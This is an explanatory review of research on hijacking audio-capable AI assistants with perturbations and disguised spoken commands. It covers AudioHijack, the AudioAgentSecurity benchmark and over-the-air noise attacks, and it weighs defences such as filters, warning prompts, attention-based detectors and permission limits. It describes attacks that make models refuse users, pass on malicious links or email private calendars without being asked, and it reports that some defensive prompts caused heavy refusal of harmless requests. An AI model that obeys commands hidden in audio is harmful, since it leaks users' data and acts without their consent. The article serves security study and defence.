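A model could fail every test of reversed speech and still be easy to hijack with a perturbation. A successful perturbation is also poor evidence that a model can recognise disguised speech. One way to tell disguised speech from a perturbation is to play the sound to several unrelated recognisers. If the sound contains real but distorted speech, a good recogniser may transcribe some of the words even if the sound wasn't made for it. A perturbation usually works much less well on models other than its target.

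### AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues presented their attack, AudioHijack, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. The attacker can alter a recording, such as a meeting, video or song, that a user will give to an assistant, but can't see or change what the user asks. The attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. The altered recording leads the model to write the attacker's text in its reply, and the model then acts on that text as though the user had asked for it.

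Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio, Gemma 3n and Ultravox. They tried to induce ten different replies from each model, and tested each altered recording with 100 user requests not used to make it, for a total of 13,000 trials. Three language models judged whether the replies showed the intended misbehaviour, such as refusing a reasonable request or passing on a malicious link. Average success across the 13 models ranged from 84% to 94%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour.

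Both ends of the paper's headline range, 79% to 96%, come from a separate test of unauthorised tool use, which covered only the three models that could use tools. On average, these models ran a web search that the user had not requested in up to 96% of trials. They read the user's calendar and emailed the entries to someone in an average of 79% of trials.

The large number of trials is good evidence that the attack works whatever the user asks, but weaker evidence about how well it would work with other recordings, because the main test used only one recording for each target reply. When Chen and colleagues altered a short passage in a longer recording for Gemma 3n, the success rate fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute one. Altering a longer passage recovered most of the loss.

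SpeechGPT was much harder to hijack, with success rates between 15% and 42%. It represents sound with only about 1,000 different audio tokens, and Chen and colleagues think this left them too little room for precise changes. Voxtral Mini had a more useful defence: it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, and success on the two-step task fell to 59%.

### Would a listener notice?

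Chen and colleagues call their changes imperceptible, but they did not test this on listeners, and according to their ethics statement, no human subjects took part in any of the experiments. They relied on formulas that compare an altered recording with a reference. For speech, the difference between the two had about 1/850 of the energy of the recording. The altered speech scored 3.16 on a standard estimate of perceived quality that runs from about 1 to 4.5, well above the scores for older ways of adding a perturbation.

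These scores are harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues compared each altered recording with a copy of the original that had natural echo, not with the original itself. AudioHijack's changes sound like room echo, so the scores measure how closely the changes resemble ordinary echo, not whether someone would notice that a recording had become more echoey.

A user probably wouldn't find a little echo suspicious, and wouldn't normally have the original recording for comparison. Even someone who noticed the echo couldn't work out the command by listening harder, whereas Lepori and Firestone's participants did so with garbled speech. Most people would plausibly miss the attack. Researchers could test this by asking people to pick out altered recordings from a set that also included naturally echoing ones.

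The altered recordings are audible, and the paper claims only that people would not perceive the changes as unusual. Press coverage overstated this, with Futurism describing the sounds as inaudible and "completely undetectable to the human ear".

### Tests on models from Microsoft and Mistral

Chen and colleagues then attacked three models through the companies' online services. For each kind of misbehaviour, they chose 50 trials that had already worked on an open model running on their own computers and sent the same sounds to the commercial versions.

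| What the attacker wanted the model to do | Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal | Mistral's Voxtral Mini | Mistral's Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that it cannot hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Take on another identity | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Use a tool without permission | 58% | 65% | 41% |

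Since these sounds had already worked once, the table overstates how often a newly made sound would succeed, but only modestly, because most attempts on the open versions worked. For tool use on Phi-4 Multimodal, an average success rate of about 85% on the open version would lower the 58% to roughly 50%. Each figure comes from 50 trials, so the margin of error can be as large as 14 points.

Voxtral Small is the most informative of the three because it has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different and much larger language model. Chen and colleagues tested it with sounds made using the open version of Voxtral Mini. The sounds worked less often in every category, and rarely when the attacker needed the model to write out an exact link. The effect of spoken words would not have depended on the language model in this way.

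AudioHijack's main limit is that the attacker needs access to the target model's parameters or to a closely related model. Chen and colleagues write that the attack still does not transfer well enough between model families, and they did not attack closed models such as Gemini. They also tested no phones, smart speakers or finished applications, and they supplied the tools that the commercial models could use. They did not test the scenario in Futurism's report, in which a video playing in the background takes over a smart speaker.

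Microsoft made a similar point in a statement to the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which Futurism quotes. It called the tests "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself" and said that it offers developers tools for adding protection. That description of the tests is accurate, but the statement includes no evidence that the added protection would stop this attack. If a developer connected the model to email without adding any, the model would have about as little protection as it had in the tests. Mistral did not respond to the magazine.

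### Commands played while the user is speaking

Liu and colleagues' AudioAgentSecurity benchmark comes closer to testing whether models can decode disguised commands, because its hidden commands do contain speech. The attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and plays a command near someone who is already talking to an AI agent. The benchmark covers eight areas of risk: smart homes, finance, media, software development, privacy, navigation, productivity and system control.

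Liu and colleagues prepared 200 pairs of instructions, each with one from a user and one from an attacker. They disguised the attacker's speech in ten ways, mixed it with the user's, and gave the mixtures to 11 models, including several versions of Gemini and Qwen and an audio version of GPT-4o. The models had simulated tools. Another language model helped to judge from the logs whether they had followed the attacker's commands. On average, the models followed them in 49.4% of trials.

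| Disguise | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3 Pro preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic command | 81.6% | 92.0% |
| Pulsed sound | 75.5% | 91.0% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 90.5% |
| High frequency | 70.6% | 86.5% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 70.5% |
| Noise-like texture | 49.0% | 74.0% |
| Changed speed | 42.3% | 78.5% |
| Scrambled frequencies | 33.0% | 66.0% |
| Inverted frequencies | 7.6% | 26.0% |
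| Whisper | 5.8% | 16.0% |

Audio sampled 16,000 times a second, the rate Whisper uses, can't represent frequencies above 8,000 hertz. If a model with that kind of input followed an ultrasonic command, the command must have been at lower frequencies by the time it reached the model. The model probably received fairly clear speech, which would explain the high score for ultrasonic commands without any ability to detect ultrasound.

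The benchmark has no reversed commands. The closest distortion it tests is frequency inversion, which swaps high and low frequencies and so flips speech in pitch rather than in time. The models followed only 7.6% of these commands on average, but Gemini 3 Pro preview followed 26.0%, as well as 66.0% of the commands with scrambled frequencies. A strong model can apparently make out some badly distorted speech, even when another voice is talking over it and the sound hasn't been tuned to that model. These figures can't predict how a model would do on reversed commands.

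The comparison of disguises in the table is also uneven. Liu and colleagues amplified the attacker's speech, reasoning that a command can be louder without becoming obvious if people find it hard to understand. Whispered words are normally easy to recognise, so the 5.8% for whispers may mean that the user's voice drowned them out. Average success also ranged from 19.7% to 60.8% depending on the phrase that introduced the attacker's command.

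Some of the apparently safer models were simply less capable. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed the fewest injected commands, at 27.0%, but it also carried out only 42.0% of users' requests when there was no attack. Gemini 3 Pro preview carried out 93.0% of users' requests and followed the most injected commands, at 69.1%. Across the 11 models, those that carried out more of users' requests also tended to follow more injected commands, with a correlation of about 0.8.

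Qwen3-Omni-Flash is an encouraging exception. It carried out 93.5% of users' requests when there was no attack but followed 45.1% of attackers' commands, 24 percentage points fewer than Gemini 3 Pro preview. A model can follow its user well without being equally easy to hijack, although 45.1% is still far too high for an agent that controls a bank account.

Attacks can also disrupt an agent without taking it over. The models carried out the user's request in 25.2% of trials on average when attacked, compared with 76.0% without an attack. Even the commands with inverted frequencies, which the models seldom followed, reduced the rate to 42.2%.

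### Speech with no acoustic disguise

The foreign-language commands succeeded 72.4% of the time, although they are undistorted and hidden only from people who don't speak the language. This suggests that an attacker may not need a sophisticated disguise if the model accepts commands from any voice.

In an even simpler test, Mousavi and colleagues added a voice repeating a wrong answer to recordings of animals, and Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy collapsed. The audio models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and a language model rated how closely it matched their reasoning for the original recording, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning). Audio Flamingo 3 averaged 4.25 when the voice named the right answer and 3.04 when it named a wrong one. Qwen2.5-Omni, which was slightly more robust, averaged 4.46 and 3.56.

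Both versions of the recording had an extra voice, so the difference between them is due to the words rather than to the distraction of hearing another voice. The model's explanation changed along with its answer, so it did not just copy the wrong answer at the end. However, the voice gave no order, and anyone listening would have heard it. The experiment shows that models can treat a stranger's words in a recording as information about the other sounds. Hidden instructions could also exploit this weakness.

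### Through a loudspeaker and a microphone

A perturbation that works as a file may not work when played aloud in a room. Sadasivan and colleagues played their computed noises through a laptop's speaker, recorded them with a phone, and gave the recordings to Qwen2-Audio. Noise computed without allowing for playback never worked. When they allowed for the changes a speaker and microphone introduce, the success rate rose to 70% with one combination of precautions and 100% with another, but two weaker combinations never worked.

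They then tested whether common ways of processing sound would stop the attack. The table compares the original file with the version that had passed through the speaker and the phone.

| Processing before the sound reached the model | Original file | Recorded through the air |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% strength or less | 100% | 100% |
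| Sample rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Sample rate changed by 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Compression with a neural network | 0%, or 50% at the highest quality | 0% |

The attack still worked after loudspeaker playback, microphone recording and mild noise reduction, but playback made it more fragile than the original file. It also succeeded every time when the model was told to ignore background noise. Sadasivan and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about a particular kind of processing could prepare the noise to withstand it.

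Each of these percentages comes from only ten replies, and the processing tests used a single target phrase, a greeting to the assistant. The results show how consistently the model responds to one noise, but give little evidence of how often a new noise would work or whether the same noise would work in another room. The study doesn't give the distance between the laptop and the phone.

An attack also counted as a success if it only made Qwen2-Audio write the attacker's phrase. In other tests the phrase was an instruction to send money, but the model could not send any. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that a real assistant might have a separate detector for its wake phrase and might ask for a password before a payment.

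The same team also tested noise that only interferes with the user's speech. In sound files, the louder version gave Qwen2-Audio a word error rate of 55%, measured against its own transcripts of the clean recordings, compared with 21% for random noise of similar strength. When they played the noise through the air, the model's confidence in its transcripts was again much lower than with random noise. Such noise could make a voice assistant unreliable, but not give it a chosen command.

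Liu and colleagues also tested their disguised commands in physical space. With the attacker's speaker half a metre from the device, average success fell from 69% when the speaker pointed straight at the device to 28% when it pointed 90 degrees away. At distances of two to five metres, foreign-language commands worked in 10 of 12 combinations of model and distance. Liu and colleagues report only one result for each combination and don't name the three models.

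The researchers describe their assumptions as conservative and call the results "realistic lower bounds". That seems too generous for the 49.4% average, which comes from mixing sound files on a computer. The drop from 69% to 28% shows how much a speaker's position alone can matter, and a real attacker would often have less control over it than a researcher.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues tested human listeners. Twenty volunteers from their laboratory asked a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, to check the weather and plan a route while the researchers played hidden commands. The volunteers did not know when a command would come or what kind it would be. They rarely noticed the ultrasonic commands, and the phone carried out about 60% of those. They often noticed noisier disguises, such as pulsed sounds. When commands were disguised with dialect or similar methods,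 they might notice a voice but not understand it.

A double-blind test during a conversation with a phone is closer to everyday life than asking people to concentrate on clips. But the volunteers knew they were in an experiment, and colleagues from a security laboratory are not typical phone users. Commands in dialects and foreign languages are hidden only from people who do not understand them. The ultrasonic commands also needed a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker, which would be conspicuous in a café.

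In a final demonstration, a hidden command made the phone share its user's location and text the link to someone else. This is the study's best evidence that such attacks can work on a finished product. But it is one demonstration on one device, and the paper describes the office where it took place as noisy in one passage and quiet in another.

### Assistants in everyday use

Voice assistants were responding to the wrong voice long before these experiments. In April 2017, Burger King broadcast a television advertisement in which an actor spoke Google's wake phrase and asked about the Whopper, so that Google Home speakers in viewers' living rooms would answer. Anyone watching could hear the question. Assistants also activate by accident, as when Siri mistook "Are you serious?" for its own name. Both kinds of event show that a device can act on speech its owner never meant as a command, but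 neither involves disguised speech or shows that the device could decode it.

A list of AI incidents can also mislead readers about what has happened outside laboratories. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry on AudioHijack, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), but it describes a demonstration by researchers, not an attack on the public. The entry's summary, which the page labels as AI-generated, makes the same exaggerated claims as Futurism about inaudible sounds and smart speakers.

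Public reports would be a poor way to count malicious attacks because victims are not supposed to notice the sound. Someone whose assistant opens a strange web page or refuses a request will probably assume that it misheard. An investigator would need the original audio to tell whether an attack had occurred. If the service had kept only a transcript of the user's request, the transcript would not show a perturbation, and an ultrasonic command might look like something the user had said.

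A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence against rare or minor attacks, but stronger evidence against frequent and costly ones, since people and banks investigate missing money. Even if criminals aren't using hidden sounds, the sounds might work and other methods might just be easier. One of the NUIT researchers told UTSA that hackers most often get into devices through social engineering, which means tricking people into installing a malicious app or visiting a malicious website.

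## Which defences have been tested, and how well they work

Defences against hidden or disguised commands can clean up the sound before it reaches the model, check the words, monitor or change what happens inside the model, or limit what the model can do afterwards. If someone hides the kitchen-light command in a song, cleaning up the sound might destroy it, while a limit on actions might make the assistant ask the user before switching on the light.

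### Cleaning up the sound

An adversarial perturbation depends on fine details of the waveform that people don't need to understand speech. Compression, resampling and noise reduction change many of those details, so they can stop the perturbation from working without losing the user's words. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, neural-network compression was the most effective of the three.

The same processing would probably do little against a command that someone has actually spoken. Compression that preserves a user's request should also preserve most of a command that is in a foreign language or played backwards. Software filters also act too late to stop ultrasonic commands, because the microphone has already shifted them to ordinary speech frequencies.

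Other perturbations are harder to disrupt. Chen and colleagues, who developed AudioHijack, distorted recordings in four ways, including resampling and filtering, and measured how much the model's output changed. They expected it to change more for attacked recordings than for harmless ones. For all four distortions, the detector's AUC was below 0.6. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked recording higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. They think such distortions fail to remove AudioHijack's changes, which resemble room echo. However, this experiment tested whether distortion reveals an attack, not whether it stops one.

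### When the attacker knows about the defence

Sadasivan and colleagues made their noise without allowing for compression. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to get past it. Let M be the model, g the defensive processing, x̃ the altered recording and t the output the attacker wants. Without knowledge of the defence, the attacker looks for a recording that satisfies the condition on the left. An adaptive attacker looks for one that satisfies the condition on the right:

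$$M(\tilde{x}) = t \qquad\qquad M(g(\tilde{x})) = t$$

A defence can therefore look perfect in an ordinary test because the attacker was solving the wrong problem.

This happened repeatedly in a study of older systems that identify people by voice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, tested 22 ways of processing sound, including smoothing, filtering and several kinds of compression. Their attacks altered recordings so that a system would identify the wrong speaker. With no defence, a system set up to recognise ten speakers correctly identified the speaker in 99.8% of normal recordings and in none of those altered by the strongest attacks.

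Adding random noise raised accuracy under those attacks to between 74% and 81%, but lowered accuracy on normal recordings to 89.2%. Most of the 22 methods became ineffective once the attacker allowed for them, and attackers with access to the system's internals could also get past the added noise. Adapting helped attackers without that access too. Under one such attack, a system protected by fixed-rate AAC compression got 76.4% of recordings right when the attacker ignored the compression and 23.1% when the attacker allowed for it.

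The best defence combined processing with adversarial training, which means training a system on both attacked and normal recordings. The processing grouped similar frames and replaced each group with its average, starting from a random grouping each time. Under a strong adaptive attack, a system for 251 speakers got 53.8% right with adversarial training alone and 85.5% with both defences.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues then tuned the attack and ran it on a sample of 1,000 recordings. Accuracy fell to 47.0% and 60.6%, which cut the combination's advantage from 32 points to 14. The combination also forced the attacker to run the system 27,500 times per recording instead of 100. Even an adaptive test may overstate how well a defence works if the attack is too weak.

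A preliminary test suggested that processing the sound also helps against hidden-voice attacks and synthetic speech, though the researchers called for more thorough tests. All these results are about identifying a speaker, and processing that corrects the identification won't necessarily stop a language model from obeying a command.

Sadasivan and colleagues found that their noise stopped working when they shifted it in time, unless they had made it to allow for such shifts. They didn't test attacks adapted in the same way to compression, resampling or noise reduction.

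### Filtering the words

A filter can check the speech in a recording before the model acts on it. The simplest kind transcribes the audio and searches the transcript for dangerous requests. VoiceShield, a classifier built on Whisper, also screens speech before the main model receives it. Feng and colleagues tested VoiceShield and a defensive prompt (a written instruction telling the model to be careful) on ten open models. The table gives average attack success rates, except in the last row.

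| Type of request | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Openly worded jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Harmful request framed as fiction | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful request among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Up to 20 ways of speaking | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Up to 20 ways of processing the recording | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
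| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The VoiceShield filter blocked nearly all the openly worded jailbreaks but made almost no difference when the attacker could try 20 ways of speaking. It also reduced the share of harmless requests answered, from 82.9% to 69.3%.

The attackers in these tests could keep trying, but they did not design their recordings around either defence, so the results may be optimistic.

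A filter for harmful content can also miss hidden commands, because their wording may be harmless. "Turn on the kitchen light" and "email my calendar to Sam" are fine when the user says them but a problem when somebody else does, and a transcript rarely shows who spoke.

### Warning the model and asking it to check itself

The defensive prompt cut average attack success from 24.5% to 6.4%, but the models then refused nearly half of all harmless requests. Some of the improvement must come from refusing more requests of every kind, but not all of it, because successful attacks fell by about three quarters while answers to harmless requests fell by about a third.

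Warnings worked much less well against AudioHijack. Chen and colleagues added a prompt to Voxtral Mini that explained the danger and gave examples of normal and attacked requests. For four of the six kinds of misbehaviour, the attack's success rate fell by less than seven percentage points. It fell further for the other two, which were refusing the user's request and passing on a malicious link. The attackers had made these sounds for the model without the warning, so the defence mostly failed even against attacks that weren't designed to beat it.

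The attacks work differently, which could explain the contrast. A jailbreak has to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and a warning can make refusal more likely. AudioHijack searches for a sound that makes the attacker's words the model's most likely output, so a warning has less effect. An instruction to ignore background noise also failed to stop the noise attack by Sadasivan and colleagues.

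Chen and colleagues also had the model compare its reply with the user's original request and report any mismatch. This check caught 28% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 4% of harmless recordings. It caught a larger share of the attacks that produced openly malicious replies, but missed almost all of those that made the model refuse to help or claim that it couldn't hear, since such replies can look like ordinary answers.

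### Looking for signs of an attack inside the model

The model's internals gave a much clearer signal. As a model writes each piece of its reply, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each part of the input. For every layer and attention head, Chen and colleagues calculated

$$D = W_{\text{data}} - W_{\text{context}}$$

where W_data is the attention paid to the recording and W_context the attention paid to the user's request. AudioHijack pulls attention towards the recording, so these differences have a recognisable pattern. A simple classifier trained on the pattern found 93% of attacked recordings, and 98% of the recordings it flagged really were attacked.

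They then tested an adaptive attacker, who tried to avoid detection by pulling the model's attention less strongly. The attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. The detector now found only 69% of attacked recordings, and 90% of its alarms were correct. They didn't test their other defences against an adaptive attacker.

Those percentages would look much worse in everyday use, where attacks are rare. Suppose that one recording in 1,000 carries an attack, and that the tests used equal numbers of attacked and harmless recordings. Out of 100,000 recordings, the results would be roughly:

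| Detector | Attacks found, out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Model checks its own reply | 28 | 4,000 |
| Attention, attacker unaware of the detector | 93 | 1,900 |
| Attention, adaptive attacker | 69 | 7,700 |

Blocking every flagged recording would annoy thousands of people to stop a few dozen attacks. Asking users to confirm the command instead would be more tolerable.

Another detector hid some of the audio tokens from the model and measured how much the model's output changed. Its AUC was 0.71 to 0.85, depending on how many tokens it hid. At the threshold where its two error rates were equal, it missed 21% to 36% of attacks and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless recordings.

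Either internal detector could miss a reversed command. The attention classifier learned the pattern of one attack, and a model that decodes a spoken command may distribute its attention much as it does for any other speech.

### Turning down irrelevant sound

Software can reduce the influence of all audio when a task doesn't need it, instead of trying to detect an attack. In *Selective Listening*, Sun, Xu and Dou (2026) gave four models written multiple-choice questions, with and without an unrelated recording. The recordings were either everyday sounds or people reading audiobooks, and none contained a hidden command or a perturbation.

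Even so, the sound often changed the answers. For Phi-4 Multimodal, the share of answers that changed ranged from 25.0% to 40.5% across the four tests. A change could be from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or between two wrong answers, so much of the effect would not show up in accuracy alone.

The researchers scaled the output of a late layer in each model's audio encoder to 25% of its normal strength, or 10% for Phi-4 Multimodal. They called the method ICAP-Gate. It looks for signs in the written instruction that the user wants the model to listen, and if it finds them, it leaves the audio at full strength. These are the results for the 14,042 general-knowledge questions accompanied by speech:

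| Model | Answers changed, no defence | Answers changed, with gate | Accuracy without sound | Accuracy with speech | Accuracy with speech and gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18.9% | 15.6% | 67.4% | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 25.2% | 20.7% | 60.4% | 59.0% | 59.8% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 40.5% | 38.7% | 64.0% | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| Voxtral Mini | 39.5% | 36.3% | 57.8% | 56.6% | 58.8% |

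The gate slightly reduced the number of changed answers in all 16 combinations of model and test. Phi-4 Multimodal still changed between 24.7% and 38.7% of its answers, and its improvements on the smaller set of science questions could be due to chance. Compared with using the sound at full strength, accuracy rose in 13 of the 16 combinations, and the largest fall was 1.6 percentage points.

Transcription didn't get worse either, because the gate leaves the audio unchanged when the user asks for a transcript. Turning the audio down permanently raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's word error rate from 17.7% to 98.6%.

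Sun and colleagues also compared the gate with two simpler defences on that model. In all four tests, more answers changed with a written instruction than with the gate. Fewer changed when they used the most common of eight answers, but this took seven to nine times as long as producing one answer normally.

A simpler solution for these tasks would be to withhold the audio when software can tell from the instruction that the question doesn't need it. The method could make a model less distractible, but if a user asks for a summary of a meeting recording that contains a hidden command, the gate stays fully open. The method therefore offers no protection in the situation that AudioHijack exploits.

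Feng and colleagues' survey describes other internal defences, including shifting a model's activations towards refusal and disabling the neurons most sensitive to an attack. These defences are mostly designed to stop harmful answers, so they might not stop a model from following an unwanted but harmless command.

### Limiting what the model can do

Restricting an assistant's permissions can limit the harm from a disguised command even if nobody detects it. An assistant without access to email, for example, can't email the user's calendar to a stranger. But five of the six kinds of misbehaviour in the AudioHijack tests, such as stating something false or passing on a malicious link, needed no tools, so restricting permissions wouldn't prevent them.

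Asking for confirmation guards against misuse of actions that the user wants the assistant to be able to take. Voxtral Mini tended to ask before sending an email, which gave some protection against AudioHijack, but a hijacked model may stop asking. It would be safer for separate software to hold the email until the user approves it on a screen that shows the recipient and the content. People who see too many of these requests may start approving them without reading, so the software should ask only before actions that could do serious harm or would be hard to undo.

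Building such limits usually falls to the developer who connects a model to other software, as Microsoft's statement about AudioHijack implied.

An assistant could also check who is speaking. This should stop a television advertisement from turning on the kitchen light, and it would work whatever language a stranger spoke. But voice checks can also be attacked, as the fall from 99.8% to 0% in the speaker-recognition study shows. Attackers in that study only had to make the system name the wrong person, which is easier than passing as a particular owner.

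Liveness detection, which tries to tell a human voice from a loudspeaker, could help with sounds played in a room, but Chen, Zhao and colleagues point out that it doesn't suit attacks that arrive as audio files. Voice checks have a similar problem with recordings the user shares. A recorded meeting may include the user's own voice, but that doesn't make everything said in it an instruction to the assistant. A sensible rule would be to treat shared recordings as material to analyse and never as a source of commands, although a hijacked model might break that rule unless other software enforces it.

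### Applying these defences to reversed speech

None of these tests used reversed commands, so what follows is inferred from how the defences work. If a separate filter transcribes each recording before an end-to-end model receives it, what happens to a reversed command depends on whether the filter, the model, both or neither can decode it.

| | Model can't decode the command | Model decodes the command |
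|---|---|---|
| **Filter can't decode it** | The filter misses the command, but the model can't follow it | The model may follow a command that nothing has checked |
| **Filter decodes it** | The filter may block a recording that posed little danger | The filter can check the command |

A filter's failure to decode a disguised command does no harm if the audio model cannot decode it either. The danger arises when the model can decode more than the filter. A developer could cause this by upgrading the model and keeping an old speech recogniser in the filter. The filter might not flag the speech as unclear, since recognisers such as Whisper can produce a fluent, harmless sentence that nobody said.

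A cascaded system avoids this mismatch if the filter checks the same transcript that the language model receives. An assistant with tools can reintroduce the mismatch by reversing the file and transcribing it again, so the filter would need to check the new transcript too.

Blocking all unintelligible speech would stop commands hidden in it, but it would also block many songs, noisy recordings and languages that the filter handles badly. It would be better to let the model report whatever it decodes but require approval for any action.
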